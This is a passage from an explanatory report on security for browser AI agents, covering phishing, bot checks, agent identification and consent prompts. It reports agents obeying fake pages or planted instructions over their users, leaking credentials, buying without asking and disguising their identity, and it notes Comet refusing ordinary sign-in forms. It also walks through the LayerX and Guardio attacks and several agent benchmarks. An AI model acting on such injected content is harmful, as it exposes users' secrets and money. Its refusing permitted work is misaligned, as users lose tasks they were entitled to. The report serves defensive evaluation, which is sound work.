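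| Password manager | Code | Nothing, unless the agent also has the password |
| Passkey | Code | Nothing, because there is no password to type |

### How well people notice the signs

The signs that rely on people never worked very well. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to look up information in online accounts, and made each sign-in look more suspicious than the last. They first removed the lock and the "https", then removed the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognise the real site, and finally replaced the sign-in page with a full-page warning. Some participants used their own accounts, and others played a fictional customer.

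| What was wrong | Entered the password, all participants | Entered the password, own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No lock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The last column is the better guide, because the role players took less care. The signs came in the same order for everyone, so the study can't show which one works best. Of the 67 participants, 61 were students.

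The design of a browser's warning can greatly affect whether people enter information on a fake website. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people buy things online and then sent them fake emails from the same shops. Nine of the ten people whose browsers gave no warning entered information on the fake site, as did nine of the ten who got a small warning box in Internet Explorer. The box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who was typing when it appeared closed it without seeing it. Internet Explorer's full-page warning stopped more people, but 9 of 20 still entered their information. Many of the Internet Explorer users had seen a similar page on sites they trusted and had learned to ignore it. None of the 20 people who got Firefox's full-page warning entered their information.

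Both studies are old, and people seem to do better in everyday browsing. *Alice in Warningland*, a later field study of over 25 million browser warnings, found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. So a fair comparison for an agent is a person who rarely notices a missing lock icon but usually obeys a warning that blocks the page.

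People also agree to things they haven't read. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 39 people on 234 deceptive web pages. Nearly all the people (97.4%) consented to privacy policies with malicious terms. Agents running GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek followed harmful instructions in such policies 66% to 74% of the time. Asking the user to watch the agent is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of page.

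### What an agent notices on a fake website

The browser draws the address bar and the lock icon outside the page, so an agent that receives only the page's contents, as text or as a screenshot, gets neither. Some agents receive the address separately as text. This can be an advantage, because a letter from another alphabet may look the same as an English one on the screen, but a program treats it as a different character.

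A user who asks her agent to deal with her email might also never see the signs that could warn her, such as the sender's address or the link that the agent opened.

Receiving the address helps only if the agent checks it. Attackers can mislead agents by changing the structure of a malicious address, and *MalURLBench* (2026) collects 61,845 such addresses to test whether models accept them. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) recorded what agents sent to fake sites. It gave seven models accounts with 15 fictional services, such as banks and shops. The models received each page's address, text and form fields, but no screenshots. Every fake site had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, and was paired with a matching genuine site.

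In one test, the user told the agent to sign in at a particular address. In the other, she asked it only to sort her inbox, which contained a request for her account details.

| Model | Leaked information when told to sign in | Didn't sign in to the genuine site | Leaked information while sorting the inbox | Didn't act on the genuine message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
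| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked information in 76.7% of cases when told to sign in. The results in the last column are less bad than they look, because the user had asked the agent only to sort her mail, so an agent that didn't sign in anywhere was arguably right.

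The models noticed some warning signs much more often than others. When told to sign in, Opus 4.8 leaked information in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain and 9.4% of cases with a certificate warning, but in 90.6% of cases where the host name was right and the connection wasn't encrypted. The unencrypted cases made up over a third of its leaks, and without them its overall rate would have been about 23%. They differ from ordinary phishing because the danger is that someone is tampering with the connection to the real site. Still, the agents compared the host name and ignored whether the address used HTTPS. All 63 people in Schechter and colleagues' test also missed the absence of HTTPS.

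When Ahmed and colleagues gave the agent the official domain and told it to compare the site's address with it, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and it completed more genuine sign-ins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. When the user asked the agent to be careful, every model leaked less, but most also completed fewer genuine sign-ins.

An agent that avoids the fake site may still leave the user's bill unpaid. In a third test, the agent could find the real site's address in the user's account records or an older email. GPT-5-mini did best, signing in safely to the real site in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test, but it never reached the real site.

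### Credentials that work on only one site

A password manager compares the page's domain with the one it has on record for the bank, a check these models often skipped. If the domains differ, it doesn't offer the password, even if the fake page looks perfect or completely persuades the model.

Passkeys go further because the user has nothing to type. When she creates one, her device makes a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. To sign her in, the bank sends a random number, and her device signs it with the private key. The browser lets a page use only the passkeys that belong to its own domain, and it includes the page's origin in the signed reply. So a fake bank can't use the real bank's passkey, and the real bank would reject a reply meant for another origin.

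Both checks work the same way when an agent operates the browser. But they protect only the secrets the password manager or the device holds. If the user pastes her password into the chat, or keeps it in a file the agent can read, the agent can type it into any website. A person can bypass her password manager in the same way, by copying out a password that it did not fill.

### Agents that already hold the secrets

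In *LoginTrap* (August 2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested how agents with private information responded to a fake sign-in page. The researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that made signing in look necessary to continue. One button in the pop-up led to a form that collected private information, but an agent could also close the pop-up.

The attacker in this test doesn't know the user's task, model or agent design. This makes the attack more realistic than one written for a single task, because the owner of a fake site usually can't know why a visitor has come. The 1,175 tasks were ordinary, such as finding information or comparing content.

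The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 using the Browser Use framework. On average, the agents clicked the sign-in button in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%, so they rarely stopped once they reached the fake form. The researchers then ran GPT-4o in three agent designs, Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 89%. Skyvern has a separate component that checks progress, which the researchers suggest may have helped it finish the form once it had accepted signing in as part of the task.

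All the agents had the private information in advance, as background to their tasks. *LoginTrap* therefore shows how readily an agent gives away secrets the user has entrusted to it, but not that a fake page can get a password out of a password manager. It also provides little evidence about the best current models, since Anthropic had already replaced Sonnet 4 with newer ones.

### Persuasion and a check before each action

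Fake sites can also ask for things other than a password. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents against social engineering, which means persuading the victim through pressure, rewards or false authority. The study ran five open-source agent frameworks with GPT-4o on 500 tasks involving shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email.

The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and rates for the five frameworks ranged only from 62.6% to 72.0%. Agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant cases and revealed sensitive details such as card or identity numbers in 56.4%. The most effective requests looked like the next step in the task or seemed to come from a trusted organisation. Each kind worked about 76% of the time.

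Knowing the facts often didn't protect the agents. In some tasks, the background information contradicted the fake page, for example by giving an organisation's real domain. The attack still succeeded 81% of the time if the page asked for something the user's task otherwise called for. Agents apparently need to be made to compare what they know with what they see, which fits the results from *CredLeakBench*.

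Wu and colleagues built a defence called Supervisor, which intercepts the agent's planned action and checks whether the page matches the known facts and whether the action is within the user's request. If either check fails, Supervisor blocks the action.

Supervisor reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 78.1%, which would leave about 15% of them succeeding. It made tasks take 7.7% longer and lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%. An existing defence, AGrail, stopped fewer attacks and lowered the completion rate to 72.4%. Adding safety advice to the agent's instructions had the smallest effect.

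This is a good trade for an agent that has no other protection, but Supervisor uses a language model for both of its checks, so an attacker might learn to mislead it as well, which the researchers didn't test. Supervisor also needs useful facts to compare. In one case where only Supervisor stopped the attack, the background information already included the fact that the job application required no sensitive information, which few users would think to mention. The study left out blocklists, so its figures don't show how an agent would do in a browser that uses one.

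### A fake shop and a fake bank

Payment details are harder to protect than passwords. A password manager can refuse to fill in a bank's password on the wrong domain, but it can't apply the same check to a card number, because the card is supposed to work at any shop.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a 2025 test of this problem in Perplexity's Comet. The security company built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the user's saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking her. It ignored an odd logo and the wrong web address, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. In other runs, Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout herself.

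Comet's blocklist, Google Safe Browsing, was switched on but didn't block the shop. This isn't surprising, because Guardio had only just made the site and a blocklist can stop only sites that someone has already found.

Guardio also sent a fake bank email from an unrelated address, with a link to a real phishing page that imitated Wells Fargo. The page had been online for several days, but Google Safe Browsing hadn't flagged it. Comet opened the link, invited the user to enter her credentials and helped to fill in the form. This attack didn't require the agent to know her password, because the agent had brought her to the fake page and treated it as genuine. A password manager that offered nothing to fill in would at least have given her a reason to stop.

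Guardio sells protection against phishing, and it didn't report how many runs ended in a purchase. The test shows that one product could fail badly in 2025, but not how often.

### Credentials copied from a signed-in account

An attacker may not need to imitate a known site. In June 2026, LayerX reported a test of six agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user asked each agent to play a game on a malicious web page. As part of the game, the page sent the agent to the user's signed-in account on the code-hosting site GitHub, where a file contained login credentials. All six agents copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker's page.

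Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, notes that the test used a harmless text file. The result would probably have been the same if the file had contained real credentials. A password manager couldn't have helped, because the secret was in ordinary text that the agent could read. A passkey for GitHub wouldn't have helped either, because the user had already signed in.

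LayerX had told the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, as Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports. Their responses varied:

- OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas.
- Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX says that it failed.
- Perplexity closed the report without making a change.
- The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond.

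This is LayerX's account, and Mascellino's article includes no replies from the vendors. LayerX gave no success rates or model versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products have both changed since the test, so a reviewer should test the current versions. LayerX recommends that agents ask for the user's approval before reading anything in a signed-in account. That would have interrupted this attack, but it could also mean many prompts for someone whose agent works in her email all day.

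### Keeping passwords away from the model

The surest way to stop an agent from typing a password into a fake site is never to give the model the password. The agent can instead ask a password manager to sign in:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and asks the password manager for help.
2. The manager compares the page's domain with the one it has saved. On a fake site it finds no match and stops.
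3. On the real site, it shows the user the site's name and asks for her approval, in a window that the agent can't click.
4. If she approves, it fills in the password, and the model learns only whether the sign-in worked.

The comparison in the second step protects the password even if the user approves every prompt without reading it. Her approval addresses a different risk, that a misled agent will try to sign in to a real site unrelated to her task.

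The password also has to stay hidden after the manager has filled it in. Guo and colleagues cite research in which malicious scripts and browser extensions read passwords from the page at this point. They also cite work showing that password managers could expose passwords by filling them in without user action. The earlier tests with masked and autofilled passwords showed that an agent may also read them.

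The agent's software therefore needs to remove password fields from whatever it sends to the model, including screenshots if the page has an option to show the password. A stricter design puts a meaningless placeholder in the form. The browser replaces it with the real password only as it sends the request to the right site, so neither the model nor a script on the page can read the password.

None of this limits what the agent can do once it has signed in. It can still read the user's bank statement and type what it learned into a fake form.

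A reviewer can test a product by setting up a dummy account on one domain and a copy of its sign-in page on another. The password manager should fill in the password only on the original domain, even if the user asks the agent to sign in on the copy. The reviewer should then ask the agent for the dummy password. If the agent answers correctly, the password has reached the model, and the password manager's domain check can no longer stop the agent from typing it into the copy.

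## Checking tests that tell people from bots

The protections described so far mostly defend users against websites, but bot checks protect the sites themselves from visitors such as programs that try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts or buy up concert tickets. A browser agent working for a customer can be hard to tell from a person, and the site may want to let it in.

### From puzzles to hidden scores

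The best-known bot check is the CAPTCHA, a task that should be easy for people and hard for machines. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in the early 2000s as a rough acronym for a public Turing test that tells computers and humans apart. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, and later ones asked visitors to pick out the pictures that contained an object such as a bus.

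The test fails if machines become good at the task, or if someone pays a person to do it for a machine. Both happened long before browser agents. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier software that solved text puzzles more than 94% of the time. Commercial solving services, which use software, paid workers or both, charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. A site can't simply make its puzzles harder, because puzzles drive away real customers.

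Vendors have moved towards checks that visitors barely notice. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 using signals about the browser, the account and the visitor's behaviour, and the site decides whether to admit the visitor, ask for more proof or refuse. Cloudflare's Turnstile also examines the browser in the background, though it may show a checkbox. The older reCAPTCHA v2 shows a picture puzzle when its background check is inconclusive.

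To see which checks sites use, Ousat and colleagues looked for four products on the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786, or about a tenth:

| Product | Sites | Share of detected checks |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

The true total is higher, because many sites put a check only on their sign-in or payment pages. The count may also overstate reCAPTCHA v3's lead, since Google encourages sites to run it in the background across many pages, while a puzzle usually appears next to a form. Still, a reviewer who tests only whether an agent can solve puzzles will miss the background checks that many sites now use.

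### How solving services and agents did

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University tested the four products on seven sign-in pages of their own. They ran each of seven commercial solving services 100 times on every page it supported, and counted a success only if the vendor's own system accepted the result.

| Check | Services that supported it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
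| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% for one, 58% for the other |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, averaging 23% |

Ousat and colleagues summarise the puzzle results as a 100% success rate, but one service struggled with hCaptcha's hard puzzles. They attribute the low rate for reCAPTCHA v3 to its hidden score, which depends on the visit itself, whereas an attacker can send a puzzle elsewhere to be solved. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why six services passed Turnstile every time, since Turnstile also works mostly in the background. Using a hidden check instead of a puzzle is therefore not enough to keep solving services out.

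The study also covered eight browser agents. The researchers gave six of them 20 attempts at each page in their standard form, and kept the others for later experiments. The results had little to do with how well an agent could reason:

- The hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern passed many of the puzzles, because their makers had added special tools for solving them.
- Manus, a commercial agent, never got through.
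- Comet refused to fill in the sign-in forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.
- Nanobrowser, an extension that works in the user's everyday browser, was the only one that passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently.

Later experiments suggested why Nanobrowser did so well. reCAPTCHA v3's scores depended much more on the state of the browser and its signed-in account than on how human the typing and clicking looked. Turnstile's results depended more on how the agent operated the browser. Changing the language model affected whether an agent finished signing in, but reCAPTCHA v3 gave every completed sign-in a high score in that experiment.

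An agent in the user's own browser may pass because the site recognises the browser. The score can be accurate for the browser even when an agent is operating it, so a site that takes a high score as evidence of a person will mistake the agent for one and get no sign of the error.

Attackers can also obtain a browser and an account that look trustworthy. Once the researchers had both, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to further attempts. They recommend tying trust to a device that an attacker can't easily imitate, and treating a solved puzzle as weak evidence that the user is human. Tying trust to a device should make abuse more expensive, but it wouldn't reveal an agent running on the customer's own device.

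These results come from a few test pages, with desktop Chrome and Google's default passing score. Google can change how it calculates scores at any time, and has since made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. The exact rates will go out of date sooner than the general finding about browsers and accounts.

### The two errors a site can make

If a council's website blocks the agent a customer is using to renew her parking permit, she may miss the deadline. But a website that admits every agent may also admit one that is testing stolen passwords. Manus's 20 failures on each page therefore count as an error by the bot check if the agent is renewing a permit, and as a success if it is testing stolen passwords.

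| Who is acting | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A customer paying a bill | A fraudster typing a stolen password |
| A program | A customer's agent, or a search engine's crawler | A program trying thousands of stolen passwords |

Even a perfect bot check would only show whether a visitor is a person or a program, but site operators need to know whether the visitor is malicious. For most of the web's history, the two questions had similar enough answers that operators could treat search crawlers as exceptions and assume that most other programs were malicious.

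Changing the passing score doesn't help if abusive agents and customers' agents get similar scores. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, any passing score admits the same share of each. The share of abusive agents admitted and the share of customers' agents blocked then always add up to 100%. For example, a passing score that admits only 10% of abusive agents also blocks 90% of customers' agents.

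Automated traffic is also too common to treat as an exception. According to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*, Cloudflare's chief executive reported in June 2026 that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content. Most of these systems aren't browser agents working for customers, but Cloudflare may have counted some agents as people, since an agent in a user's own browser is hard to recognise.

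A site can still limit what any visitor does, for example by slowing down repeated failed sign-ins or asking for a password again before a payment. To treat different agents differently, it needs other evidence:

| Evidence | What the site can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Which published key the agent used | Whether the user wanted this action |
| Anonymous token | An issuer approved the visitor | Which visitor it is, or whether a person is present |
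| Personhood credential | A real person obtained it | Whether that person or an agent is using it now |
| Payment network credential | The network recognises the agent or its permission to pay | Whether someone has misled the agent about what to buy |

### Agents that sign their requests

Every browser sends a line of text called the User-Agent string, which names the browser, but any program can send the same text. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, replaces this claim with a signature:

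1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address.
3. The site gets the public key from that address and checks the signature.

The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), explains that a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent that a stranger has misled still signs what it sends, so a fraudulent bank transfer could arrive with both a valid signature and a valid CSRF token.

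The basic signature ties a request to a site, but not to a particular page or to the contents of a form. Someone who copied a signed request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Agents can choose to sign more of the request, and a bank should require this before it relies on a signature for anything important.

An operator with a bad reputation can also start again with a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. They add that a site can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, an ordinary program or an attacker. A site that blocked all unsigned traffic would turn away most people.

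Large companies already use Web Bot Auth, although it isn't a finished standard. The IETF working group adopted its first draft in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* says the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by April. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, lists Google, Shopify and OpenAI among the companies that sign requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as its first "signed agents". Services from Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel check signatures for the sites they protect.

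Most of these examples are crawlers or agents that run on a company's own computers, where the company can keep the private key secret. An agentic browser runs on the user's machine, so anyone could try to extract a key shipped with every copy. The vendor would need to give each installation its own key or sign requests on its own servers. The browser would also have to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's when both work in the same logged-in session. A vendor may sign requests for one agent and not another, so a reviewer should ask whether the particular product signs its requests.

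### Anonymous tokens and personhood credentials

A signature lets every site recognise the same agent operator, while anonymous tokens let a site accept a visitor without identifying them. An issuer first runs a check, such as whether the visitor has an account in good standing, and then supplies tokens that it can't link to the visitor when they use them. A site can verify that a token is genuine, and limiting the supply of tokens restricts how many requests one visitor can make.

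The IETF published standards for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. Apple had already built a version into its devices in 2022 so that participating sites could show fewer CAPTCHAs. But in Apple's version the issuer vouches for a device and an account, so an agent that operates the device's browser might get the same approval.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system for agents that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much an agent sends, without tying a request to a particular sender. This fits the site's problem better than testing whether a visitor is human. But it was still an early proposal in July 2026, and sites would have to decide which credential issuers to trust.

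Personhood credentials address a different problem, that of one person posing as many. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer would give a person only one, so nobody could claim a thousand free trials with fake accounts. The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which scans people's irises and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Regulators in several countries have restricted it over privacy concerns, and shops and banks don't generally require such a credential.

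A person can lend a credential that proves they are human, sell access to it, or let an agent use it. That may be acceptable if the site only wants to limit each person to one account, but not if it needs to know that the person read a page or chose to click. Passkeys have the same limitation, because an agent can keep working after the user signs in.

### Payment networks' schemes

Shops are more specifically concerned with whether they will get paid and who will bear the loss if the customer disputes the purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, introduced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent, so the network can recognise that agent's purchases and apply the cardholder's limits. Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to shops using the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth.

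Either scheme gives a shop a good reason to admit an agent that a bot check would have blocked. An agent-specific token is also safer than a card number, since a thief can do less with it on another site. But neither scheme can show that the agent chose the right product or that the shop is honest. If a disguised advertisement leads an approved agent to the wrong item at a permitted price, the payment may look normal.

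Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the end of 2025, but a card's eligibility doesn't show that shops recognise agents or that customers use them. The schemes also cover only purchases, so they don't help a webmail provider decide whether to let an agent read a customer's messages.

### Whether agents must identify themselves

All of these schemes leave open whether an agent has to use them. Amazon argues that it must, at least in Amazon's store. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon says Comet presented itself as Google Chrome and so posed as a human customer. Amazon wants to know when an agent is using a customer's private account, partly because attackers might take control of the agent. The attacks on Comet described earlier make this concern reasonable.

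Amazon also has commercial reasons. Advertisers pay it to show products to people, and Amazon argues that it must filter out ad views by agents before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. In September 2026 an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

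The opposing view is that a browser works for its user. Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla and co-wrote the proposal for anonymous bot authentication, defends this view on his blog, Educated Guesswork. He points out that browsers have long imitated each other's User-Agent strings because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string, for example, includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". He also argues that a customer who chooses Comet may want it to ignore the sponsored products that Amazon has an interest in showing her.

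Identifying itself can also get an agent blocked. In November 2025, Modern Retail reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the openly named agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants, including Buy For Me (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). An agent maker therefore has good reason to doubt that a site will use the agent's disclosure only for security.

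Both sides have a point, but disclosure alone is weak security because attackers won't identify themselves honestly. It's more useful when a site offers something in return, such as account access with an extra confirmation before each purchase. If sites block agents that identify themselves, honest agents have less reason to do so. Anonymous tokens might ease this dispute by letting a site limit agents without learning whose they are, but they wouldn't satisfy a retailer that wants to decide which companies can shop in its store.

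### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute began before Comet's release, when Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that Amazon alleges got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking an earlier agreement to keep agents out of the store until the companies had agreed terms.

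Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's customer accounts. It reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if the customers had. An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), along with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others.

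On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

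EFF welcomed the court's conclusion as legally and technically correct. Amazon asked the court to reconsider and argued in a filing quoted by MLex (2026) that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling was a preliminary judgment about Amazon's chances of success under two anti-hacking laws, and it did not establish a general right to send an agent to any website. Cooley notes that the judges left open claims based on contracts and other grounds. The judges also suggested that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

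This could give vendors an incentive to run agents on the user's computer, where the ruling gives them more protection, instead of on their own servers. Agents on the user's computer are harder for sites to identify and may have access to all of the user's logged-in sessions. An agent on a company's servers can sign its requests fairly easily and often has no access to the user's everyday browser.

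Amazon has since turned to contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case is back in the district court, and the appeals court's ruling doesn't settle the contract claims.

Amazon had started blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, the evening before. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, although Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Since Amazon was able to block Muse, it evidently recognised the assistant without a signature. Identification alone wouldn't have met Amazon's demands, because it had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon's notice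 to Muse's users relied on conditions that "our customers have agreed" to. To win against Perplexity on similar grounds, Amazon may have to show that Perplexity either accepted those conditions too or wrongly led customers to break them.

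## Checking prompts that ask for the user's consent

Some security checks require the user to act and, unlike bot checks, take for granted that the user is a person. The user might have to click before a pop-up opens, allow a site to use the camera, touch a security key or confirm a payment. Whether an agent can do this for the user depends mostly on where the click or touch has to happen.

| Check | What the browser or device observes | Can an agent satisfy it? |
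|---|---|---|
| User activation | A click, touch or key press that the browser treats as real input | Probably, if its software sends input through the browser |
| Camera or location prompt | A click on the browser's own "Allow" button | Only if it can operate the browser's interface, though it can use permissions the user gave earlier |
| Passkey | A touch, fingerprint or PIN | Not on a separate device, but possibly if the key is in software on the same computer |
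| Payment button | An ordinary click in a logged-in session | Yes, unless something outside the page also requires the user |

### Clicks that unlock browser features

According to the *User interaction* chapter of WHATWG's HTML standard, a click or key press counts as user activation only if the browser marks it as trusted, meaning the browser generated it from input. When a script in a page clicks a button, the browser marks the event as untrusted, so a page can't supply its own activation.

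The standard's rules on activation don't mention AI agents, so whether an agent's click counts depends on how its software makes the click. A click from a script running inside the page shouldn't count, but one sent through the browser's input system, as a mouse click would be, probably does. The evidence that it does is indirect. Browser makers share a test for activation by mouse click, and the copy on Searchfox, a site for searching Firefox's source code, loads a tool for automating the browser, which suggests that automated clicks can count.

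A reviewer can test whether a particular product registers an agent's click as user activation. Pages can read the browser's activation record, so a harmless test page can display it after the agent presses a button.

According to the standard, activation should last a few seconds at most, so that the user can connect her click with what follows. Eric (2020), in the blog post *browser basics user gestures* (last checked in June 2025), gives Chrome's limit as five seconds, longer than in the earlier Chrome design. He calls this a weak protection that sometimes allows unwanted actions and sometimes blocks wanted ones. With an agent, the user may be in another window when the pop-up opens, in which case nobody connects the click with the pop-up.

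Some of the limits work even when no person is watching. When a page uses a click to open a pop-up, the browser cancels the activation for every frame in that tab, so one click can't open several pop-ups. But a click inside a frame also activates the page around it, so an agent that closes a framed advertisement may let the outer page open a pop-up.

### Permission to use the camera or location

Browsers show permission prompts for the camera or location in their own interface, outside the page. An agent that can act only inside pages can't press "Allow", so the user has to answer. But an agent that controls the whole screen might press it for the user.

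The browser may also have saved an earlier answer. If the user once allowed a video-meeting site to use her camera, an agent that joins a meeting there could turn the camera on without a new prompt. A reviewer should therefore check the browser's stored permissions before giving an agent access to the user's everyday profile.

The closest evidence on how agents answer such prompts comes from phones. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) interrupted ordinary tasks with imitation Android permission prompts. The agents ran on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and could read which app was requesting permission and why.

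In one test, agents working on a calendar task allowed a permission request from the Calendar app in 26 of 32 runs, but never allowed the same request from a music app. Distrusting the music app was sensible, but the result also means that the agents based their decision largely on the name in the prompt. Results also varied by model, with GPT-5 allowing Calendar's request in 6 of 8 runs and Qwen in 4 of 8. Telling the agents to be more careful reduced unnecessary grants, but not consistently, and the agents then sometimes refused permissions that the task needed.

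A browser's prompt also names the site making the request, so a site with a plausible name might benefit in the same way. How often this would happen can't be estimated from the phone results.

### The touch that a passkey requires

The standard behind passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), whose third version became final in August 2026. It calls the device or program that holds the user's keys an authenticator, and it distinguishes between three things that are easy to confuse:

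- **User presence** means that someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. The result is a simple yes or no.
- **User verification** means that the authenticator checked a fingerprint, PIN or password to tell one user from another.
- **User consent** means that the user agreed to what she was asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt.

An authenticator can detect a touch or check a fingerprint, but it can't verify that the user understood the prompt. If a misled agent starts signing in to a real site and the user touches her security key out of habit, the site receives a valid signature.

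The touch is still much harder for an agent to supply than a click. An agent can press "Sign in" on the page, but it can't touch a USB security key or put a finger on a phone. The standard also allows authenticators to be ordinary software on the user's computer. With these, the user might only have to type a PIN, which an agent could do if it knew the PIN and controlled the whole computer. So a reviewer should record whether the site accepts passkeys and where the user has to act.

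The standard makes one exception, for creating a passkey. If the user has already consented to creating one, a site can ask the browser to create it without a prominent prompt, and the authenticator then doesn't have to test for the user's presence. Signing in always requires user presence or verification.

A bank could ask the user to touch her authenticator again before each transfer. This would stop an agent from completing a payment while she is away, but she still might not see what she is paying for. In the standard's sign-in example, the authenticator shows the available accounts and the site requesting the sign-in, but no amount or recipient.

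### How products hand decisions back to the user

Unless a shop or bank requires another step before a payment, the user has to rely on the confirmations the agent's maker built in.

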